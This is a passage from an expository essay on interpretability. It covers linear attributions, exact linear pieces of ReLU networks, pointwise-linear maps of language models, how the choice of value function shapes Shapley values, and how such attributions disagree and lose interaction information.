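The theorem is less damaging than it may sound. The bad neighbourhood might be far from any input that people care about. The proof also doesn't require the explanations to be linear, so it applies equally to small decision trees and any other class of simple models that doesn't contain the network. And the theorem concerns one explanation at a time, while the critics object to a large collection of them. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood.

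Some attribution methods are not linear fits of this kind. Han and colleagues list six, including DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as a remedy for saturation. Han and colleagues also point out that LIME doesn't strictly approximate the network when its linear function takes on/off switches for patches, because the network takes pixel values instead. Still, the premise holds well enough for gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, the methods at the centre of the dispute.

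### A complete list of linear pieces

ReLU networks consist of exactly linear pieces, so we can use them to check whether a full set of local linear fits would amount to an interpretation if the fits were exact, as a defender might hope. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that computes these pieces.

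OpenBox relies on each ReLU unit being either on or off for a given input, where "off" means that its output is zero. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is a chain of matrix multiplications that combine into a single linear function. All inputs with the same on/off pattern share this function, and they form a convex polytope (a region with flat sides) because a linear inequality determines whether each unit is on. For each new pattern it finds in the training data, OpenBox stores the linear function and the inequalities that bound its region.

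Chu and colleagues tested the method on small networks that distinguish ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. On 600 test images for each task, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME's predictions were somewhat inaccurate for boots and bags and very inaccurate for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities it gave fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's explanations were also more stable. About half the images had exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour, because both were in the same region. For the rest, the explanations differed even though they were exact.

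So the pieces describe the network exactly, and together with their boundaries they predict its responses, but listing them takes a lot of numbers. The network for boots and bags has only ten hidden units, and OpenBox found 78 pieces. Each piece needs a weight for every one of the 784 pixels, which makes 61,152 numbers, not counting the boundaries. The network has 6,304 weights and constants, so in this case the list of exact local explanations is almost ten times as long as a full description of the network.

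Chu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, writing that explaining inputs one by one is "far from the understanding of the overall behavior" of a network. Their solution is to provide the full set of pieces, but whether this works depends on how many there are.

A network with one hidden layer and two inputs has a manageable number. Each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane, so the pieces are the areas between the lines. Imagine drawing the lines one at a time. The $k$-th line crosses at most $k - 1$ earlier ones, which cut it into at most $k$ segments, and each segment splits one existing area in two. Twenty units therefore give at most

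$$1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 211$$

pieces. With $n$ units and $d$ inputs the limit is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j},$$

where any term with $j > n$ is zero. For 20 units and 20 inputs, this comes to $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, which is every possible on/off pattern.

Depth can produce as many pieces with a single input. Consider the "tent map", which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is at most 1/2, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1:

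$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

Applying $T$ folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its original length. The graph of $T$ has two linear pieces, one going up and one going down. Applying $T$ twice gives a graph with two tents and four pieces, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. A network of 20 layers with two units each can apply $T$ 20 times, so its 40 units produce 1,048,576 pieces, while 40 units in a single layer could produce at most 41.

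Yet this network can be described very briefly as "fold twenty times". Anyone who knows the rule can work out the output at 0.3 by hand. The first three folds give 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, after which the values alternate between 0.8 and 0.4, and the twentieth is 0.8. The rule and a list of the million pieces are both true and both predict every output, but the list is too long for anyone to read.

Attributions do not help here. The gradient at 0.3 is 1,048,576, so the tangent predicts an output of about 105.7 at 0.3001, although the network never outputs more than 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, with a baseline of 0, both return 0.8, as completeness requires. A large collection of these attributions would only be a table of the network's outputs. Plotting them would in theory trace out the whole function, but its million zigzags would be too close together to distinguish.

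The tent map shows that perfect local fits don't guarantee understanding, but it is an artificial example. Networks that learn from data seem to have far fewer linear regions than they could. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) builds on this earlier finding and adds that the regions have simple shapes.

Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on two-dimensional data and found 266 linear pieces, far fewer than the 4,194,304 conceivable on/off patterns of those units. They explain that there are so few because whether a unit in a later layer is on depends heavily on the layers before it. But 266 is still a lot for a network with two inputs, and the networks people most want to understand are many millions of times larger.

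### A linear map that is exact at one input

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, generally have no linear regions because their components curve smoothly. Surprisingly, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) presents linear maps that reproduce these networks' outputs almost perfectly.

Golden uses the fact that each nonlinear step in many of these models has the form $A(x) \cdot x$, a multiplier that depends on the input, times the input itself. A simple case is the swish function, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, which plays roughly the same role in some language models as ReLU does in other networks. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we freeze the multiplier at 0.881, we get the linear function $0.881x$, which also gives 1.762 at $x = 2$. Golden does the same for attention, the step in which the model combines information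 from different words, and for the steps that rescale the model's internal values. (Attribution graphs, which trace contributions between a language model's internal features, also freeze attention.) Differentiating the frozen model then gives one matrix for each token, meaning a word or part of a word in the input. Golden calls the set of matrices $J_i^+$ the "detached Jacobian". Multiplying each matrix by the vector that represents its token, and adding up the results, gives the model's output:

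$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*.$$

The output is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The sum matched it to about one part in a million in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, three families of openly available models. A later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used higher-precision calculations and got the error below one part in ten trillion, so the remaining error is probably just rounding.

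But the match holds only at the input that supplied the frozen multipliers. For the swish function, freezing the multiplier at $x = 2$ gives a line with slope 0.88. At $x = -2$ this line gives −1.762, while the true output is −0.238. The line isn't tangent to the function at $x = 2$ either, since the function's slope there is 1.09. Golden reports that the detached Jacobian becomes "extremely different" a short distance away and must be recomputed for every input. The later version of the paper replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear", which describes the result better.

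It is also easy to find a linear map that is exact at a single point. If a process turns 2 into 7, multiplying 2 by 3.5 gives the same result, whatever the process was. If Golden's maps explain anything, it is because they follow the model's own steps, and the tiny error alone doesn't show that they do.

Golden defends the narrow range by arguing that a language model's inputs are words, so there is no obvious reason to care about the points between them, which represent nothing. This is a fair answer to the worry about tiny changes to the input, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict what the model will do when one word replaces another. That is a larger change, and the matrices computed for the original sentence aren't guaranteed to work for the new one.

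These explanations are also long. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so the explanation of one prediction from eight tokens contains about 75 million numbers.

Golden nevertheless suggests that interpreting a model could become the "difficult but tractable problem of analyzing many equivalent linear systems". The critics deny this. The best evidence for Golden's view is that a few directions account for most of the matrices' effect, and many of these directions correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words include "bridge", "highway" and "exit".

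Some of this structure also carries over to other inputs. Golden took a matrix from the middle of a model as it processed "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the processing of unrelated sentences. Qwen 3 then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge, while Llama 3.1's output placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon and described it as probably the name of a trail. These are pilot results, with one example from each of three models. They suggest that a matrix can contain information that is useful for other inputs, but they don't give a way to predict how the matrices change from one input to the next.

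### Shapley values are not tangents

A gradient describes the tangent to the network's function at one point, and the critics' argument often assumes that Shapley values do too. Shapley values instead average how much the output changes when a feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value. They still come from a linear fit, but one that extends all the way to the baseline.

The tangent to the tent map goes wrong because it extends a steep slope far beyond the tiny interval where the slope holds. Shapley values can't go wrong in this way, because each one is an average of differences between two values of the value function. With 20 features and a fixed baseline, the calculation uses 1,048,576 outputs of the network, so the result is not local in the way that a tangent is. A more accurate criticism is that the method reduces about a million outputs to 20 numbers.

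Shapley values also lack the main advantage of tangents, which is that a tangent to a smooth function is accurate close enough to the input. Shapley values aren't designed to describe the effects of small changes, so they aren't guaranteed to be accurate for them.

### When a few pieces are enough

The conclusion that linear pieces can't add up to an interpretation is also false for some functions. An income-tax schedule is a list of linear pieces, and people understand it because it has only a few brackets and it is clear where each one starts. The network $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is no harder to understand, because it has two linear pieces and one boundary. A description of them passes all three tests of an explanation.

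Chu and colleagues came close to this with a trained network. When they required its weights to be sparse and never negative, the network that told boots from bags went from 78 pieces to 3, and its test accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent. The weights also became easier to interpret as parts of the images. However, an ordinary linear classifier already achieved 99.7 percent on this task, so there was little nonlinearity to explain. On the harder task of telling coats from pullovers, the linear classifier achieved 83.9 percent and the unconstrained network 86.8 percent, and the constraints reduced the number of pieces only from 23 to 18.

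*ExplainReduce* (2025) starts with a trained network and a local model for every item in a dataset, then selects a few of these models, a "proxy set", that together approximate the whole network. One measure of success is coverage, the share of items that the selected models approximate well enough. The method directly tests the critics' conclusion for any particular network. If five local models cover 95 percent of the data, they seem to reveal a great deal about the network. But a person with a new input also needs to know which of the five applies, and the rule for choosing could be as complicated as the network.

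Some evidence suggests that linear descriptions can also apply more widely inside language models. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) approximates GPT-2-large with a linear model of only 32 dimensions. Within a given context, the linear model captured almost perfectly how the output shifts when researchers add a signal at each layer, on tasks such as detecting irony and hate speech. It therefore predicts the effects of interventions rather than only reproducing one output. The agreement also improved steadily with model size. But the linear model holds only within a context, so a reader would still need to know how it changes between contexts.

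The same gap remains when linear explanations are part of a network's design. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) describes networks, called PiNets, that compute a separate list of coefficients $\pi(x)$ for each input and use it to combine interpretable features $z$:

$$f(x) = \pi(x) \cdot z.$$

The network uses these exact coefficients, so a poor fit is not a concern. But the paper acknowledges that this design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients. A person can read the coefficients for one input without knowing what they will be for another. A thousand lists of coefficients would help only if we could find a pattern in $\pi$ from them, and whether we can depends on what else we know about the function. For instance, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that a gradient is informative about a function known to be linear but not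 about one that could be any polynomial.

### Structure shared between pieces

The number of pieces can also make a network look much harder to understand than it is. The simplest example, from Dmitry Vaintrob's blog post *On polytopes*, is a single layer that applies ReLU separately to each of $d$ inputs. Each input can be positive or negative, so the layer has $2^d$ pieces. For the 784 pixels of a small image this is about $10^{236}$, but the layer only replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum of its outputs is a model without interactions, so $d$ dependence plots, each with a single bend, describe it completely.

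The linear functions that make up a ReLU network are never independent of each other. When an input crosses the boundary between two regions, usually only one unit switches on or off, so the functions on the two sides differ only by what passes through that unit. This is how 6,304 weights and constants could produce 61,152 coefficients in the network for boots and bags. The coefficients combine the same parts in different ways, and a good interpretation would describe those parts and the rule for combining them.

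In 2022, researchers proposed a "polytope lens" for finding such structure. They suggested treating groups of neighbouring regions as the basic units of meaning in a network, because neighbouring regions transform their inputs in similar ways. In an image network, they found that region boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. But they did not yet have a way to break the regions down into features that people could understand separately.

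Vaintrob argues that the exact shapes of the regions are mostly noise. If someone approximates the curve $y = \sin(x)$ with straight lines between randomly chosen points, the lengths of the lines will depend mainly on the random choice, so studying them won't reveal much about the sine function. The average density of the boundaries is more useful. It is a rough measure of curvature, because a curve that bends sharply needs more lines for a good approximation. Vaintrob cites research that found many boundaries near the training examples early in training, and later fewer there and more between the classes. Vaintrob thinks that curvature explains this pattern better than the regions do, and that piecewise-linear behaviour at a much larger scale than the exact regions may also be worth studying.

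Some readers of *On polytopes* defended the geometric approach. One pointed out that any ReLU network is a difference of two convex functions, each of which is the maximum of a set of linear functions and therefore easier to analyse. For example,

$$\min(1, x_1 + x_2) = (1 + x_1 + x_2) - \max(1, x_1 + x_2).$$

Vaintrob replied that the choice of ReLU is incidental, since other activation functions work as well or better, and asked for a concrete prediction that the geometry makes possible. Another reader suggested applications to linear programming, a branch of optimisation, but none to trained networks.

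Vaintrob's scepticism about individual regions seems right, and it strengthens the case against reading linear pieces one at a time. But it weakens the claim that we can learn nothing from many pieces together, since a statistic such as the density of boundaries describes the collection rather than any single piece. The critics' conclusion is therefore best read as a claim about unorganised lists. Local linear approximations can be data for an interpretation, but someone still has to find the rule that connects them, and nobody knows in general how short that rule is for large networks.

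## The view that an attribution answers only the question built into it

Some researchers take a position between the defenders and the critics. They hold that an attribution correctly answers a narrow question, which depends on the baseline and the value function, but that people misinterpret it when they treat it as the answer to a different question. Sarpong and Commey argue for a version of this view. Their central claim is that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they consider it usually "ill-posed" to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues also supports this view, because it implies that the best explanation depends on the neighbourhood.

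### Three ways to leave a feature out

A network needs a value for every feature, so anyone who calculates $v(S)$ has to decide what to put in place of the features outside $S$. There are three common choices. The *single-reference* value function takes the missing values from one baseline input $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the actual values of the features in $S$, and $x'_{\bar S}$ for the baseline values of all the others. The *marginal* value function draws the replacements from a whole distribution, such as the training data, and averages the outputs:

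$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X'}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The replacements need not fit with the features that stay. The *conditional* value function does make them fit, by averaging only over inputs that share the actual values of the features in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, but when features are correlated, they can disagree about whether a feature matters at all.

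Suppose a bank's model uses only whether an applicant has missed a payment, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where an output of 1 means rejection. The second feature is whether the applicant has an overdraft. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have an overdraft, and the two features match for 90 percent of applicants. The table gives attributions for the rejection of an applicant who has both a missed payment and an overdraft, with (0, 0) as the single reference.

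| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Missed payment | Overdraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The overdraft gets credit in the last row because 90 percent of applicants with an overdraft have also missed a payment. Adding the overdraft first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding it second changes nothing, so its credit is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2.

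None of these rows contains a mistake. The marginal version is for people who want to know which features the model uses, since it always gives zero to a feature the model ignores. Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly, who developed a framework for Shapley explanations, consider this property desirable and find it paradoxical to credit an ignored feature.

The conditional version is for people who want to know what a feature reveals about the output. If $x_1$ is the applicant's district and $x_2$ is the applicant's ethnic group, a model that uses only the district could still discriminate by ethnicity, and an auditor would want to know. The conditional version would give ethnicity some credit, while the marginal version would give it none.

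The single-reference version compares the applicant with one other case, and its result depends heavily on which case is used. If the reference is an applicant who missed a payment but has no overdraft, both attributions are zero, because the bank rejects that applicant too.

Readers can't tell from the name "SHAP" which of these questions a number corresponds to, because SHAP's definition is conditional but Kernel SHAP in effect calculates the marginal version, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

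### What each choice costs

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22". The marginal version runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Suppose a dataset has two features and a third that is always their product. To explain the input (1, 2, 2), the marginal version keeps the first two values and replaces the third, say with 5. No real input looks like (1, 2, 5), so the model has learned little about such inputs, yet its output on them still affects the attribution. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones Kernel SHAP uses, so its explanations make the models look fair.

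The conditional version avoids such inputs, but with $n$ features it requires researchers to estimate or model $2^n$ distributions. Its results also depend on which columns are in the table. If the bank stores the overdraft twice, the missed payment gets 0.233 and each copy of the overdraft gets 0.133. Together the copies get more credit (0.267) than the missed payment, which is the only feature the model uses, although the model hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results for this reason.

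One response is to bring in knowledge of causes. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, study a fourth value function, the expected outcome if someone intervened in the world to set the features in $S$ to their actual values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)].$$

Let the outcome $Y$ be the bank's decision. If overdrafts cause missed payments, and nothing else connects the two, giving someone an overdraft makes a missed payment more likely, and the attributions are 0.3 and 0.2, as in the conditional version. If missed payments cause overdrafts instead, giving someone an overdraft has no effect on the decision, and the attributions are 0.5 and 0, as in the marginal version. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which answer is right. The method also needs a causal model of the applicants,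 either from experts or from an algorithm that learns one. Witter and colleagues show how to calculate the attributions with much less computation when the causal graph is sparse, but they still need a correct graph.

### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

If different methods answer different questions, we should expect them to disagree often. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often they do. The researchers began by interviewing 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

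Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The tests covered eight models and four datasets of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs.

For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

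Too little sampling can't explain the results for defendants, because with only seven features the researchers could calculate the Shapley values exactly, and they ran the other methods until the results settled. The methods also formed two pairs that disagreed strongly with each other: the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients.

Attribution methods can rank features differently even for a linear model. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient × input is (3, 10), which ranks the second higher, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) give the same result. Both rankings are right, because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the other methods measure how much of the output each feature supplies.

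Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may also disagree because complex models are harder to approximate, which could lead to "differently false explanations". They found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. But this could also be because the methods answer different questions. When a model is nearly linear, its slope is similar everywhere, so methods that use different neighbourhoods will give similar answers. Different questions clearly cause some of the disagreement, but the experiments don't show how much.

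The researchers also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP most often, in 67 percent of the disagreements where it was an option, and gradient × input least often, in 7 percent. Their most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper, that one explanation matched their intuition, and that LIME and SHAP suit tables. But one participant gave a reason about what the method measures, objecting that the gradient might hold only "very locally". Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

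Measuring the fit doesn't settle the matter either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that researchers have proposed many such measures, leaving users unsure how to proceed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This training could be useful if it makes a model simpler, but two methods can agree without either answering the user's question.

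Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, so that readers can at least see which question the numbers answer. It grew out of five choices that they find behind the various methods:

| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent |
| Reference | What the input is compared with |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input |
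| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby |
| Conservation rule | What quantity a method preserves as it passes the output back through the layers |

The checklist would prevent some mistakes. Someone who reads that an overdraft contributed 0.2 to a rejection would probably conclude that closing the account would help, unless they also read that the study used the conditional value function. But that information only helps readers who understand what it means. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent and still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

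### Does anyone ask these questions?

Kumar and colleagues' more basic objection is that Shapley values don't answer the questions people have, and no checklist can meet it. According to research in the social sciences, people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Because of completeness, Shapley values can answer one such question, "Why $f(x)$ rather than the average?" But a model may never output the average. The bank's model returns only 0 or 1, so no applicant would ask why the decision was 1 rather than 0.5.

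Merrick and Taly choose the reference inputs deliberately, so that the question becomes "Why $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$?" for a reference $r$ that the user cares about. This is a clear improvement, but Kumar and colleagues reply that each Shapley value is still an average over many smaller comparisons, one for each set of features that could already be present. People don't usually give weight to every possible comparison. For example, suppose a species of beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. Asked why a beetle has long wings, people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, even if they know which mutation the beetle has. But when a beetle with one mutation is compared with a beetle that has neither the mutation nor the right temperature, the temperature and the mutation each get a Shapley value of 0.5.

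Sometimes the average contains almost no information. For example, suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with a mean of zero. At the input (1, 2, 10) the output is 20. The expected output is zero until all three features are known, so whichever feature is added last gets the full 20, and averaging over the orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 6.67. Each value is just the output divided by three, so a user learns nothing from them about how the features differ.

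People may also want to know how to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score $2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, and since the average score is 0, the attribution to $x$ is plus 2. This person might try to raise $x$ because it is above average and its contribution is positive, but 2 is the highest possible score, so any change to $x$ would lower the score.

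In each of these examples the attribution is correct, and a careful user could avoid the mistake. The objection is that avoiding it would require knowing so much about the model that the attribution would add little.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that Shapley values fail even at ranking features by importance. They use a standard from logic, under which a set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to some sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

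In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) describe a small college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The classifier is a decision tree with three features: whether the student is an honours student, whether they come from an urban household, and whether they study humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for everyone else.

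Now consider an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. The prediction is 1, and honours status alone guarantees it. Without honours status, no combination of the other features would give a prediction of 1. Honours status is therefore the only relevant feature. But if all 12 combinations of features are equally likely, its Shapley value is exactly zero:

| Features already known | Expected activities | After adding honours status | Change | Weight |
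|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban household | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| Urban household and sciences | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

Honours status lowers the expected number when the field of study is unknown, because it rules out the arts students with 4 or 7 activities. It raises the expected number when the student is known to study sciences. The weighted changes cancel out, so honours status gets zero, while the irrelevant features get 0.083 for the urban household and −0.5 for the sciences.

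The ranking also depends on predictions for very different students. If the tree predicts 2 and 3 for the arts students instead of 4 and 7, and nothing changes for honours or science students, honours status moves from last place to first. The values become 0.278 for honours status, 0.028 for the household and −0.222 for the field.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal here because the features are independent, so switching between them doesn't help. The problem also isn't limited to decision trees. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents a continuous function of two real-valued features in which the relevant feature also has a Shapley value of zero.

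A supporter of the middle position can reply that zero is the right answer to how honours status shifts the expected number of activities. Someone who wants to know why the prediction is 1 should ask about that instead. If the model's output is taken to be whether the prediction is 1, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0 and 0. One can also use a single reference, such as a humanities student from a non-urban household who isn't an honours student, which gives values of 1, 0 and 0.

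This reply works for the college example, but not in general. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reports that switching to a yes-or-no output removes the problem for classifiers with more than two classes, but not for those whose features and outputs are all yes or no. A check of all 65,536 such functions with four features found that 62 percent had at least one input for which an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one. The problem was less common across individual cases, occurring in about 105,000 of roughly a million combinations of function and input.

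Some of these problems depend on a strict logical definition of relevance. Take a model that returns 1 if either of two features is 1, and the input (0, 1). The second feature guarantees the output, so the first is irrelevant under this definition. If all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.125 and 0.375. The negative value makes sense because learning that the first feature is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely if the second is still unknown. The logical definition leaves out this kind of evidence, which some users might want. But people often use attributions to pick out the most important features, and for that purpose a feature that makes no difference shouldn't rank first.

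### Repairing the value function

Marques-Silva and Huang don't object to Shapley's formula itself. Their repair, which they developed with Olivier Létoffé, keeps it and replaces the value function:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the college example, every set with honours status has the value 1 and every other set has 0, so the attributions are 1, 0 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues report a proof that a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The outputs can also be labels such as "cat" and "dog", because the calculation never averages them.

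Checking whether a set of features guarantees the prediction is hard for complex models. The nuSHAP software, introduced in *The Explanation Game* (2025) by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, therefore checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. It then estimates the Shapley values by a sampling method with known error bounds. But the guarantee covers only the sample, and a set of features can look sufficient just because no other input in the sample has the same values for those features.

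Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for one on adults' incomes, and 0.00 for the digits, where the model was a neural network. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which is fair for the digits but too strong for the iris data. Because the tools use different value functions, a low overlap shows that the choice of question matters a great deal. It doesn't establish Marques-Silva's claim that SHAP's rankings are poor, since we would need another reason to prefer one question to the other.

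Asking which sets of features are sufficient for a prediction is clearer than asking for a feature's average contribution over the orders in which features can be added, and it is probably the better question for someone who wants to know what guaranteed a decision. But nuSHAP still reduces the answer to one number per feature. Two features each get 0.5 whether either one guarantees the prediction alone or both are required, so the scores lose a distinction that the list of sufficient sets preserves. Marques-Silva describes nuSHAP as still a prototype.

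### What a precise question achieves

Attributions can be true if the question is specified. Once we know the value function and the baseline, the numbers in the bank and college examples are exactly true, and results from different methods that seem to contradict each other are often answers to different questions.

The test of prediction is harder for this view to meet. Stating the question precisely tells a reader what the numbers are averages of, but the reader still can't recover the individual outputs from those averages. If a rejected applicant wants to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision, the bank can find out by running the model once more with the debt removed, without any attribution. As people make their questions more precise, a direct test will more often serve them better than an attribution.

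Attributions are still useful when the question is how to divide up a difference. A bank may want to know how much of the gap between two applicants' scores comes from income and how much from debts, or a hospital which of a thousand measurements to investigate first. In these cases, an attribution with a single, well-chosen reference can explain the difference between two outputs, though not the network itself.

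People who hold the middle position accept most of what the critics claim about whether attributions explain a network, because a collection of narrow answers still lacks the rule that connects them. They think the critics are mistaken only in treating narrow answers as wrong.

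## What one number per feature leaves out when features interact

A feature's attribution combines its effect on its own and its effect in combination with other features into one number, which can hide how the features interact. Three small models illustrate this. The network $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ acts as an OR, since it outputs 1 if either feature is present. The network $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ acts as an AND, since it outputs 1 only if both are present. In the third model, the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, each feature adds 0.5 regardless of the other.

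At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the OR, AND and average models all output 1, and in each model both features have a Shapley value of 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same values. But if $x_2$ changes to 0, the OR model still outputs 1, the AND model outputs 0 and the average outputs 0.5. Subtracting $x_2$'s attribution from the original output gives 0.5, which is correct only for the average.

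### How the Shapley value splits joint effects

We can see what went missing by separating each model's output into effects of single features and effects of groups. The joint effect of a group $S$ is whatever the group adds beyond the effects of all the smaller groups inside it:

$$m(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |L|}\, v(L).$$

For a pair of features, the interaction is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$. Game theorists call such interactions Harsanyi dividends, and they are the same as the "team bonuses" in the proof that only Shapley values are consistent.

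| Model | Effect of $x_1$ alone | Effect of $x_2$ alone | Joint effect | Output with $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The joint effect is negative for the OR model because the features duplicate each other, and positive for the AND model because they need each other. As the proof showed, the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the features involved:

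$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

This gives $1 - 0.5$ for the OR model, $0 + 0.5$ for the AND model and $0.5 + 0$ for the average. The parts can't be recovered from their sum, because any model with two single effects of $a$ and a joint effect of $1 - 2a$ has the same attribution. Its output with $x_2 = 0$ is $a$, which could be any number.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, conclude from this formula that we can't tell from the Shapley values for a single prediction whether the model relies on separate effects or on complicated interactions. They also conclude that a feature that takes part in several interactions can still have a Shapley value of zero if those interactions differ in sign.

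### Counting what is lost

A value function on $n$ features has $2^n$ values, one for each subset of the features. If we measure them from the baseline output, the empty set's value is zero and the other $2^n - 1$ are free to vary. The Shapley formula reduces these to $n$ numbers. Because the formula is linear, the value functions whose Shapley values are all zero form a vector space, the null space, with $2^n - 1 - n$ dimensions. Adding any nonzero function in the null space to a value function changes its outputs but not its attribution. With two features, the null space has one dimension, which corresponds to the choice of $a$. With ten features, it has 1,013 of the 1,023 dimensions.

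This is a count of what could be lost. A model without interactions has no joint effects, so its attributions lose nothing. Any other linear formula that returned ten numbers would discard at least as much as Shapley values do. How much the loss matters in practice depends on how large the joint effects are and on what the reader wants to do with the numbers.

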